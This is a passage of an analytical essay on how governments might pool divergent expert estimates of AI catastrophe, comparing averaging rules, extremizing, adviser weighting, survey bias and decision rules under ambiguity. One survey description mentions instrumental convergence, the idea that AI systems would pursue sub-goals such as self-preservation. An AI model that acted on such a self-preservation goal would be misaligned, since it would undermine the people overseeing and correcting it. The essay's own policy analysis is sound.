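The rules ranked in the same order on the Brier score. In the first column, a log score of 0.370 means that the pooled forecast typically gave a probability of 69.1% to the outcome that occurred, compared with 68.4% for the median and 67.6% for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule, since even the weighted arithmetic mean beat the unweighted geometric mean of odds.

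The median came second, which is some evidence against the argument that extreme answers are mostly noise. If they were, the median, which ignores their size, should have beaten a rule that is very sensitive to it. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2016) also cites work in which paying attention to contrarian minorities improved the pooled forecast.

In 1978 David Seaver studied 11 groups of four people on 100 general-knowledge questions, and the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well. The individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, and without more extreme answers the two rules seldom give very different results.

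Recent work on AI forecasters shows that pooling helps, but gives less evidence about which rule to use. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a system built on the language model GPT-5.1 on 1,587 questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Pooling ten runs on each question improved the Brier score by 6.57%, but the study didn't compare different kinds of average. All ten runs came from one model with the same training, so most of the gain probably came from cancelling random variation between runs. Pooling the estimates of people who disagree about the future of AI is a different problem, because their differences aren't just random variation.

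### Why a pooled estimate may need to be more extreme

Averaging doesn't properly combine evidence that experts hold separately. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Two experts have each privately seen a different flip land heads, so each puts the chance of heads tomorrow at 2/3, and any average of their forecasts is also 2/3. Someone who knew about both flips would say 3/4, but if the experts had seen the same flip, 2/3 would be right.

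The effect can be much larger for a rare event. Suppose two advisers both start from 1%, and independent evidence brings each of them to 10%. Any average of their estimates is 10%. But each adviser's evidence multiplied the odds by 11, so the combined evidence multiplies them by 121, which gives a probability of 55%.

Extremizing is the usual correction. It moves the pooled estimate further from a reference point, here the probability from which the advisers started. If a is the average of their log-odds, b is the log-odds of the reference point and d is the extremizing factor, then

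extremized log-odds = b + d × (a − b).

With d = 2 and a reference point of 1%, the two advisers' 10% correctly becomes 55%. For n advisers, d should be n if their evidence is fully independent and 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged, if they all have the same evidence.

Many published methods use 50% as the reference point. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) multiplies the log-odds of the pooled estimate by a constant, which pushes estimates below 50% towards 0% and those above 50% towards 100%. For the advisers at 10%, a constant of 2 gives 1.2%, although their evidence supports 55%.

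Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that how extreme a forecast is should be measured from the base rate, the frequency everyone would expect without further information. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, though it would be less extreme if measured from 50%.

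On the seven-adviser panel, the reference point determines whether extremizing raises or lowers the estimate. The geometric mean of odds is 1.8%, and a factor of 1.5 changes it as follows:

| Reference point | Extremized estimate | 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.3% | pass |
| 1% | 2.4% | pass |
| 10% | 0.74% | fail |
| 50% | 0.25% | fail |

With a factor of 2.5, which Baron and colleagues use as an illustration, the estimate would be 59% if the reference point were 0.1%, and 0.005% if it were 50%. The choice of reference point can thus matter more than the choice between the two means, and people disagree about which reference point is right for AI catastrophe.

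Baron and colleagues use 50% because, they suggest, forecasters who know they are missing information move their answers towards 50% to be safe. Each forecaster may be right to do so, but the group has more of the information and can be more confident. This is plausible for a question such as whether a prime minister will leave office by a certain date. But an adviser who feels ignorant about AI would probably move towards whatever rate of catastrophe they consider normal, which could be very low, rather than towards 50%.

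Baron and colleagues give a second reason for extremizing, which applies to the arithmetic mean but not to the median and arguably not to the mean of the log-odds. Near 0% or 100%, estimates can err further in one direction than in the other. If the best estimate is 1% and two forecasters get the odds wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, they will give about 9.2% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is then 4.6%, which is much too high. On this account, extremizing the arithmetic mean towards zero partly corrects a distortion that averaging the log-odds would have avoided.

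### How much to extremize

If all seven advisers had started from 0.1% and had found entirely separate evidence, the right factor would be 7, and the pooled probability of catastrophe would exceed 99.99%. That figure isn't credible, because the advisers have read many of the same papers. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when experts have information in common that the decision-maker lacks, the average should be extremized less, and sometimes even moved back towards the base rate. They add that this overlap is common, since experts often have similar training and use similar models.

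The size of the correction also depends on how much evidence each expert has. In one of Lichtendahl and colleagues' models, all the experts share some background data, and each then studies further cases separately. Suppose two experts share data on 100 cases with one disaster, and each finds five disasters in another 100 cases. Each reports 6 in 200, or 3%. All the data together contain 11 disasters in 300 cases, or 3.7%, because averaging the reports counts the shared data twice. If each expert had instead studied 10,000 new cases and again reported 3%, the right figure would be 3.01%, so the arithmetic mean would need almost no correction.

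Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a factor that can be chosen without knowing what the experts know. They imagine an adversary who chooses the experts' information to make the pooled estimate as bad as possible. In general, no method can offer a useful guarantee against such an adversary, but a guarantee is possible if, roughly, each additional expert adds less information than the one before. The best factor for a large panel is then about 1.73, measured from the experts' shared starting point. Their analysis concerns estimates of quantities, so applying it to log-odds is an extrapolation. To use the factor, a government would also need to know its advisers' starting point, which the analysis doesn't provide.

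### The evidence on extremizing

In the first year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, Baron and colleagues collected forecasts from 1,973 people. They extremized the arithmetic mean and the median away from 50% on 80 questions with two possible answers, separately for people who rated themselves more and less expert:

| Forecasters | Rule | Brier score without extremizing | Best factor | Brier score with that factor |
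|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Arithmetic mean | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Arithmetic mean | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |

Extremizing improved every score. In both groups, the median was better than the arithmetic mean before extremizing and worse afterwards. But Baron and colleagues chose the extremizing factors after they knew the outcomes, which makes the gains look larger than a forecaster could have achieved at the time. They also mention other groups whose best factor was below 1, presumably because those judgments were already too extreme. Their paper is a companion to the 2014 study of 69 events and shares several of its authors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

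On Metaculus, most of the geometric mean of odds' lead over the arithmetic mean seems to have come from making the forecasts of an overly timid crowd more extreme. On a slightly larger set of 899 questions, extremizing with the best factor improved the geometric mean's log score from 0.370 to 0.350 and the arithmetic mean's from 0.392 to 0.355, which shrank the gap between them from 0.022 to 0.005. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways a pooling rule can improve accuracy: reducing bias, reducing noise and making better use of information. Much of the geometric mean's lead seems to come from reducing bias, and that part of the lead would disappear in a crowd without that bias.

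The same data support Lichtendahl and colleagues on the reference point. The answer was yes for about 36% of the questions. With Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, extremizing from 50% gave a log score of 0.351, while extremizing from 36% gave 0.340, the best result of any method in the comparison. A forecaster wouldn't have known the 36% rate in advance, although it seems to have been fairly stable over time.

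Other results show that extremizing can easily go wrong. On the first set of Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 worsened the log score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.370 to 0.386. Metaculus forecasters also became much less underconfident after 2020, which left less for extremizing to correct. When the analyst chose the factor from each previous hundred questions, the result over the most recent 200 or so was almost the same as with the ordinary geometric mean of odds. Yuan and colleagues tried a related correction on their AI forecaster, Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. It made the Brier score 1.68% worse.

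Extremizing can also look successful by luck. Suppose each of 69 independent events, as many as in the 2014 study, has a 1% probability, and someone lowers every forecast from 1% to 0.1%. There is a 50% chance that none of the events happens. If none does, the lowered forecasts score better on every question, even though they are too low by a factor of ten.

### Applying the record to AI catastrophe

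The Metaculus comparison recorded forecasts only between 1% and 99%. On that scale, the three least worried of the seven advisers would all have had to answer 1%. The geometric mean of odds would then rise from 1.8% to 5.3%, and the arithmetic mean only from 14.1% to 14.4%. Both results would meet a 2% threshold. The data therefore do not directly support letting an answer of 0.01% or 0.1% pull the pooled estimate below that threshold, as happens when the government applies the geometric mean of odds to the original panel.

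Average scores also give little weight to errors between 0.1% and 5%. Baron and colleagues make the reason clear by deriving the Brier score from decisions. They take the case of doctors who treat a patient if the probability of a disease is above a threshold T. Treating a healthy patient costs T, and failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − T. Suppose that all the doctors receive the same forecast P, that their thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and that the patient is sick. Every doctor with a threshold above P makes a mistake, and the average cost is

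∫ (1 − T) dT, from P to 1, = (1 − P)² / 2.

This is half the Brier score, so the forecast with the best expected Brier score also serves these doctors best on average. But fewer than 5% of them have thresholds between 0.1% and 5%. Forecasting 0.1% when the correct probability is 5% adds only 0.0024 to the expected Brier score, the same as forecasting 45.1% when the correct probability is 50%. Only the first error would change the decision of a government with a threshold of 2%.

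The derivation also assumes that the harms from a miss and a false alarm add up to the same total in every decision. For AI catastrophe, thresholds are low because failing to act could do vastly more harm than acting unnecessarily. A 2% threshold implies that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, so a relevant test would count 49 points for each miss and one for each false alarm, on questions with probabilities near 2%. The published comparisons report average scores instead. In *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2024) similarly warn that extremizing forecasts away from 50% can improve calibration in many settings but still cause problems in some decisions.

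The log score penalises underestimates of rare events more heavily, but it needs many cases to do so. If one forecaster gives each event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, about 254 separate events must fail to happen before the evidence favours 0.1% by ten to one. Questions about AI catastrophe by 2100 won't provide that many cases in time to be useful. The tournament questions that Baron and colleagues used were open for 56 days on average.

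For human extinction, even waiting until 2101 wouldn't show which rule forecasts best. Anyone who checks the forecasts then will find that people survived, so the lowest forecast will do best on both scores. If the seven advisers had estimated the risk of extinction, the rule that takes the lowest estimate would rank first and the rule that takes the highest would rank last, whether the risk had been one in a million or 90%.

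In a *Financial Times* column of September 2026, Tim Harford discusses the usual way to test forecasters, which is to set a deadline and wait. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford suggests that the smaller losses, which people can observe, may be informative about the larger risks.

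Smaller disasters could also help to test pooling rules. Suppose a panel estimated the chance of each of 18 separate AI accidents, and its estimates for each were spread like those of the seven advisers, with a geometric mean of odds of 1.8% and an arithmetic mean of 14.1%. If none of the accidents happened, the evidence would favour 1.8% by about 11 to 1. One accident would leave the evidence almost even, and two would favour 14.1% by about 7 to 1. This would be better evidence than election forecasts, but it might still mislead, because people who disagree about a costly software failure may be weighing different facts about the software, while those who disagree about extinction may be divided over whether humans could keep control of AI at all.

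Defenders of the forecasting record can reply that no better evidence is available. The theoretical arguments show that each average is right under certain assumptions, but nobody can verify those assumptions for AI. The forecasting scores, by contrast, come from people who disagreed about real events. A government that uses the geometric mean of odds for elections and wars therefore needs a reason other than disliking the result to use another rule for AI. So does a company that normally takes the arithmetic mean but switches to the geometric mean of odds when its own product is under review.

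This reply is a fair demand for consistency, and it means that pointing out the limits of the record isn't enough to justify the arithmetic mean, which did worse in the tests and is equally untested on extinction. But there are specific reasons to doubt that the geometric mean's advantage carries over. Most of its lead on Metaculus came from correcting timid forecasts, and it isn't clear that people who give estimates as far apart as 0.01% and 60% are too timid, or in which direction. A bias towards dramatic outcomes could matter just as much. Metaculus users used to overestimate the chance of much-discussed events, and for a while the best simple rule pulled every forecast towards zero. When the analysis was repeated later, that rule had lost its advantage.

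A government that wanted to stay within the tested range could raise every estimate below 1% to 1% before taking the geometric mean of odds. For the seven advisers this gives 5.3%, enough to meet a 5% threshold. The adviser who says 0.01% could fairly object that this ignores whatever evidence led to such a low number. If every adviser said 0.01%, the pooled estimate would be 1%, which is 100 times what each of them estimated.

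## Whose estimates should count, and for how much?

Before a government can apply a pooling rule, somebody has to choose the panel and decide how much weight each member gets. These choices can change the pooled estimate as much as the choice of rule can. The government needs a reason even for giving every panel member equal weight.

### Counting one source several times

Suppose the government discovers that the three least worried of its seven advisers, at 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.4%, all took their view from the same report. It decides to count them once, at 0.1%. Or suppose the three most worried, at 10%, 25% and 60%, turn out to share a source, and the government counts them once, at 25%:

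| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven advisers | 14.1% | 3% | 1.8% |
| Three lowest count once, as 0.1% | 19.6% | 10% | 6.6% |
| Three highest count once, as 25% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0.53% |

After merging the unworried advisers, all three rules meet a threshold of 5%. After merging the worried ones, only the arithmetic mean does, and the other two results are below 1%. The geometric mean of odds in the first case (6.6%) is higher than the arithmetic mean in the second (5.7%), so on this panel, who relied on whom can matter more than which average the government prefers. The method of merging also matters a little. If the three worried advisers each kept a third of a vote, the arithmetic mean would be 7.0% instead of 5.7%.

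Counting three people as one is right only if they added nothing to what they read. Someone who has checked a report's reasoning and still agrees with it provides some evidence that the report is sound. A standard formula from statistics covers the cases in between. If the errors of any two of n people have a correlation of ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the group is worth

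n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With ρ = 0.5, three advisers are worth 1.5. If each of the three unworried advisers therefore gets half a vote, the arithmetic mean is 17.9% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.2%.

Nobody can measure ρ, the correlation between estimators' errors, for AI catastrophe, but even a low value makes a large group count as far fewer independent estimators. If ρ were only 0.1 for the 241 language models that Kauk questioned, they would count as fewer than ten independent models, and at 0.5 as about two.

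Human panels share sources too. The briefing material for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' median was 3%. The superforecasters had the same list and their median was 0.38%, so the list didn't determine anyone's answer. Still, a government that averaged the experts' figure with one of the listed surveys might be counting some of the same opinions twice. Asking advisers what their estimates are based on, and which published estimates they had already seen, would at least show where double counting is likely.

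### Weights from a track record

The best-known method for turning a track record into weights is the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer "seed" questions about quantities that they don't know but the organiser does, or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below them. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and over many questions the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

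The calibration score measures how well an expert's results match those shares. If pᵢ are the expected shares and sᵢ the observed ones, the mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

With N questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2N × I, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by chance. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over the range of plausible answers. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The organiser uses these weights in an arithmetic mean.

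Suppose two experts each answer twenty seed questions. For the first, the truth falls into the four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as expected, so the calibration score is 1. The second gives narrower ranges, and the truth falls into the intervals 4, 6, 6 and 4 times. The mismatch is 0.311, which gives a calibration score of about 0.006. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, that expert gets only about 1.2% of the total weight. If these experts are the advisers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%, the pooled estimate is 9.9% when the well-calibrated one said 10%, and 0.22% when the well-calibrated one said 0.1%. With a 2% threshold, the government would act in the first case but not in the second, so its decision would depend on which adviser did better on the twenty seed questions.

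That would be reasonable if people who did well on the seed questions also tended to judge AI catastrophe well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tests a similar assumption. By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Institute compared participants' accuracy on those questions with their long-term risk estimates, and every correlation was close to zero. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

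The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four questions about AI, which covered progress on benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

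A government that weighted each group by the probability the group had given to what happened, and treated the four outcomes as independent, would give the experts about 65 times the superforecasters' weight. But all four outcomes reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than most people expected, so 3 to 1 may be fairer. The median estimate of extinction from AI was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The arithmetic mean of these medians is 1.7% with equal weights, 2.3% at 3 to 1 and 3.0% at 65 to 1. Giving the experts more weight for their better record on AI would therefore meet a 2% threshold at either ratio, while equal weights would not.

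The climate questions are a reason for caution about this. Domain experts there also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, in which case the AI experts were right partly because AI happened to move fast.

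### Skill at predicting other people's answers

Participants gave their own estimates on the tournament's long-range questions, but nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. The tournament instead gave them "reciprocal" scores for how well they predicted the estimates of the other experts and superforecasters. Participants with higher reciprocal scores were generally less worried. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best scores, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole.

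The case for using these scores as weights is that predicting the answers of informed people requires understanding their evidence and reasoning, and some evidence suggests that people who do this well are also more accurate on short-range questions. Whether they are more accurate about 2100 is unknown. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together, so their higher scores may partly reflect how well they knew each other.

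The link between low estimates and good scores may also arise because people tend to overestimate how much others agree with them. On a panel where most answers are low, someone who believes 30% and makes this mistake will overestimate the others' answers and score poorly, whether or not 30% is right. On a panel of mostly worried people, the same mistake would lower the scores of the unworried. So the scores are weak grounds for giving less weight to people with high estimates.

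### Knowing the subject and knowing the arguments

Superforecasters usually know less about AI than the people who build it. The tournament's results on AI progress suggest that this mattered in 2022, but it's less clear that it still does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, participants predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters have evidently changed their minds about the speed of progress, but they may still understand the technology less well than the experts do.

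Whether AI kills most of humanity also depends on weapons, disease, supply chains and how governments react, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of these. A government could reasonably give AI researchers' estimates most of the weight on what the systems will be able to do, and other specialists' estimates most of the weight on whether people could stop them.

Some people argue that the relevant expertise is familiarity with the arguments about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew four terms from the safety literature. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% said they knew it at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or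 had only heard the name. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, a government should give less weight to sceptics who haven't read the arguments. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Much of that correlation may come from the professional safety researchers who made up about 9% of the sample, since they know the terms from their work and were far more worried than everyone else.

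Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in it, but that is no reason to give their views extra weight. In a small experiment within Field's survey, participants rated the same statements before and after reading a randomly assigned passage, in some cases a direct argument about AI risk. Their views barely changed, and the data didn't show that the passages had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if unfamiliarity were the main reason people weren't more worried, their views would probably have shifted more.

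The most worried participants were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. Tests of machine-learning knowledge and safety knowledge would therefore probably shift the pooled estimate in opposite directions, so a government that used only one would favour one side.

### Who ends up in the sample

A survey can give weight only to the estimates of people who answer it. Portfolio reports a response rate of about 10% for AI Impacts' latest survey. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts drew its list of researchers to invite from venues where those companies publish less and less.

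It isn't clear whether including more company researchers would raise or lower the survey's estimates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI could rapidly speed up its own development. This suggests that including more company researchers would raise the estimates. But in Field's earlier survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, though there were fewer than twenty of them and they weren't necessarily from leading companies. Company employees also have a financial interest in the answer.

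Samples of safety researchers have a more predictable bias, because a person who puts the risk at 0.01% has little reason to spend a career reducing it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Among those interviewed, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Audiences select themselves in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event had a median estimate of about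 50% beforehand, ten times the 2023 median among surveyed AI researchers on a similar question.

Critics have accused AI Impacts' surveys of a similar bias. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, says he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because many took the danger for granted. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objects that the list of venues left out AI ethics conferences, and suspects that busy senior people are less likely to reply. Others point to the survey's funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the dangers of AI.

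AI Impacts has replied to most of this, mainly using the 2023 survey, whose 15% response rate is about normal for a survey of its size. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were offered payment. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest when extinction came up. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

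This last check is strong evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the 5%. It is weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who don't take part because they dislike the question, since nobody knows what they would have answered. In 2024, AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons, but only twelve replied, two of whom objected to the likely consequences of such research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers might give low estimates because they like AI, or high ones because they expect it to become very powerful.

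How much this uncertainty matters depends on the pooling rule. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If only a tenth of those invited replied, the median for everyone invited would fall below 10% if just under half of the non-respondents put the risk that high. The arithmetic mean is much less sensitive to non-response. It was about 18% among respondents, and at the same response rate it would fall below 10% for everyone invited only if non-respondents averaged about 9% or less, half the respondents' average.

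AI researchers can seem much less worried when they are asked a different question. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that when a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. But someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry, so it can't be pooled with estimates of its probability.

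### Judging advisers by their answers

The credible set contains the estimates that a government takes seriously enough to count. Deciding whose estimates belong in it is an extreme form of weighting, because anyone left out has a weight of zero. The easiest mistake is to exclude people because their answers seem too high or too low. The panel is there to find out what the risk is, and if a government removes every estimate it finds unbelievable, the result will mostly reflect the opinion it already had.

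Measuring credibility by distance from the panel's pooled estimate doesn't solve this, because the advisers who count as credible are then the ones who roughly agree with the result of whichever pooling rule the government chose. Suppose the government drops any of the seven advisers whose odds differ from the pooled odds by more than a factor of ten. If it starts from the arithmetic mean of 14.1%, it drops the three lowest estimates, and the mean of the other four is 24.5%. If it starts from the geometric mean of odds, 1.8%, it drops the two lowest and the two highest, and the geometric mean of the remaining odds is 2.3%.

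An answer can still be evidence about the person who gave it. An adviser who gives a higher probability of catastrophe by 2030 than by 2050 has made a mistake, whatever the true risk is. And if the government has good independent reasons to think the risk is near 1%, an answer of 60% counts somewhat against the adviser. The honest way to use those reasons is to add the government's own estimate to the panel. An eighth estimate of 1% would lower the arithmetic mean from 14.1% to 12.4%. Using the same opinion to disqualify the adviser who said 60% would lower the mean to 6.4%, and nobody would have to defend the 1%.

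Fixing the criteria before anyone answers removes much of this freedom. AI Impacts invites everyone it can contact who published at six chosen venues in a given year, so it can't drop a researcher for giving an inconvenient estimate. A government could likewise fix the criteria for its credible set in advance, along with how it will treat shared sources and incoherent answers. Where a criterion needs judgment, such as whether an adviser's reasons are serious, the people applying it could read the reasons with the numbers removed.

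Fixing the criteria in advance doesn't make them neutral. In a decade of surveys, superforecasters have tended to give low estimates and safety researchers high ones, so anyone choosing a panel can get a low or high result by specifying the right profession. AI Impacts had fixed its list in advance, and Mitchell still complained that it left out ethics conferences. A government could ask people who disagree about AI risk to negotiate the criteria, and then draw the panel by lot from everyone who qualifies. The panel would need many more than seven members, because in such a small group the draw could decide whether the estimate meets the threshold.

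## Should the highest or the lowest credible estimate decide?

Who sits on the panel matters most when a single estimate decides. A government that follows its most worried adviser acts at every threshold up to 60%, while one that follows its least worried adviser acts at none above 0.01%. Each policy has a serious theory behind it, although both look crude beside an average. Economists developed these theories for people who can't settle on one probability and keep a set of them instead. A government that finds all seven advisers credible is in roughly that position.

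### Judging each option by its worst case

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. A bet on the right colour wins $100. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but would rather bet on the urn with the known mix. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black would have to think black has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If they also prefer it when betting on red, they would have to think the same about red, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

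Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that people who know too little to form one probability consider a set of them. They then judge each option by the lowest expected utility that any probability in the set gives it. Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If Π is the set and u measures how good an outcome is, the value of option f is

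V(f) = min E_π[u(f)], taken over every π in Π.

The person picks the option with the highest minimum, hence the name maxmin. If the unknown urn might contain anything from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth $40 at worst, compared with $50 for the known urn.

In the version published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions must choose this way. Most of the conditions are standard. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, meaning that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Someone might accept this because mixing can remove uncertainty about the chance of winning. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives exactly a 50% chance, whatever the unknown urn contains.

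The earlier safety measure costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of a loss of 1,000. The expected loss rises with the probability of catastrophe whether or not the government acts, so under maxmin the worst case for both options is the highest estimate, 60%. The expected loss is then 600 if the government does nothing and 1 + 0.9 × 600 = 541 if it takes the measure, so it acts. In general, a government using maxmin acts whenever the highest estimate is at least the usual threshold, C / (rL).

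The government would also act if the measure cost 59, because 59 + 540 is still below 600. At the arithmetic mean of 14.1%, the measure saves an expected 14, so the government would be paying about four times the expected benefit because of one adviser's estimate. It would pay the same even if the other six advisers all changed their estimates to zero.

A supporter of maxmin can reply that the 14.1% assumes each adviser has a one-in-seven chance of being right, which is also a claim about the world, and the government may have no grounds for it. This is a good reply if the government has no idea whom to believe. But most governments could at least say that the adviser at 60% is more likely to be wrong than right. Under maxmin, that opinion has no effect unless it is strong enough to remove the adviser from the set.

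### Mixing the worst case with the best

A less extreme approach, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he gave a first account of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases in a 1951 discussion paper, and Kenneth Arrow then seems to have helped him refine it. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, a much older text that appeared online in 2011) considers complete ignorance, where the results of an action depend on an unknown state of the world.

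Later economists applied the same mixture to sets of probabilities and called it α-maxmin. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an option's value is α times its lowest expected utility plus (1 − α) times its highest, and a higher α means a stronger dislike of uncertainty. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses this model for a central planner because the model does not require the planner to say how likely each probability in the set is to be right.

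For the safety measure, both options look worst at the highest estimate and best at the lowest, so the Hurwicz rule becomes a pooling rule:

pooled estimate = w × highest + (1 − w) × lowest,

where w is the weight on the highest estimate. Very little weight is enough to meet the four thresholds used for the seven advisers:

| Threshold | Weight on the 60% estimate needed to meet it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% |
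| 2% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 16.7% |

A government that gives nine-tenths of the weight to the lowest estimate and the rest to the highest, 60%, still gets a pooled estimate of 6.0%. That figure would be the same to one decimal place if the least worried adviser had said zero, so on this panel the pooled estimate is in practice the highest estimate multiplied by its weight, w. If the most worried adviser had said 99% instead of 60%, a weight of only 1.0% on that estimate would be enough to meet the 1% threshold.

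The choice of w is hard to defend because it reflects how cautious the government is, and no evidence about AI bears on it directly. On this panel, the geometric mean of odds, the median and the arithmetic mean correspond to weights of about 3%, 5% and 23%, so an official could reproduce any of them by picking w. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* also mentions rules in which the weights depend on the best and worst values, which adds more choices.

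All these rules give the same result whether the five advisers in the middle agree with the lowest estimate or the highest. That would make sense if the government were completely ignorant, but it has heard from seven informed people.

### Giving bad cases more weight

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer a way to be cautious that uses every estimate. "Ambiguity" is their word for doubt about which probability is right. One of their examples is a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, gets different answers, and has some opinion about how credible each expert is. An option's value is

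V(f) = μ₁φ(E₁[u(f)]) + μ₂φ(E₂[u(f)]) + … + μₙφ(Eₙ[u(f)]).

Here E₁[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if the first expert is right, and μ₁ is the chance that the first expert is right. The function φ represents the manager's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives the same choices as the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If φ curves downward, so that each further gain adds less than the one before, a drop in expected utility matters more to the manager than an equal rise.

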